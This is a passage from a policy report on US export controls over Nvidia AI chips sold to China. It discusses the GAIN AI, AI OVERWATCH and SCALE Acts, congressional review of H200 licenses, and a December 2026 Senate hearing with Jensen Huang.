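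Huang was right that developers depend on Nvidia's software. In April 2026 the Select Committee found that most Chinese companies still relied on CUDA, while a dozen Chinese chipmakers offered mutually incompatible software. But this dependence had lasted through years of export controls because developers kept using old, rented and smuggled Nvidia chips, so it is doubtful that large licensed sales were necessary to maintain it.

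Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's chip industry association, said that China was importing chips "to catch up better", in a remark the Select Committee quoted. He expected China eventually to draw level or take the lead. Under that plan, Chinese companies would use Nvidia's chips to stay competitive until Huawei could replace them, so the sales would delay Huawei's growth only for as long as that suited Beijing.

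Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200 sales equaled about 4 percent of its $57 billion total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier, so it is difficult to argue that American research depended on that money.

### The GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH Acts

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. It was Congress's first serious attempt to write into law the argument that chips are scarce and sales to China leave fewer for Americans. Senator Jim Banks (R-IN) sponsored it with Warren's support, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025.

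Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. If so, the act would have caused the company little more than paperwork and delay. Huang still called it even more harmful than the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, according to The Business Times, and negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill in December 2025. The January rule kept a weaker version of the idea. It required exporters to certify that there was enough supply but gave American buyers no right to buy first.

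The AI OVERWATCH Act addressed a different concern, the president's freedom to change the rules. Brian Mast (R-FL), chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, modeled it on the law governing arms sales. His version would give Congress 30 days to review a license for advanced chips and a procedure for blocking it. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 a week after its January hearing.

This kind of review would give Congress little power to block a license, because both chambers would have to pass a resolution and the president could veto it. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The review would still have required the administration to defend the H200 decision before the chips shipped. Without it, Moolenaar had to request that defense in a letter.

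The Select Committee endorsed the bill in April 2026, along with a proposal called the SCALE Act, which would tie the limit on American sales to what China could make for itself. The SCALE Act comes closest to testing Sacks's argument because Nvidia could sell a chip only if Chinese factories can produce a comparable one in large numbers, which is when an American sale might take business from Huawei. Setting the limit would require an estimate of China's output, and estimates of Huawei's production had already varied widely.

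By December 2026 the main provision of the AI OVERWATCH Act was a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Like the Chip Security Act, it was in the House's final version of the defense bill. The ban would stop the president from approving Blackwell sales as he had approved H200 sales. Faisal reported that Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case, so the act would not reverse the H200 approval, which had prompted much of the act's support.

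Warren got her public hearing with Huang on 3 December 2026, exactly a year after his private meeting with the committee's Republicans. She asked why "our government let him" profit at the expense of national security, according to the unofficial *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Huang could answer only for Nvidia, not for the government. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he refused to appear on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).
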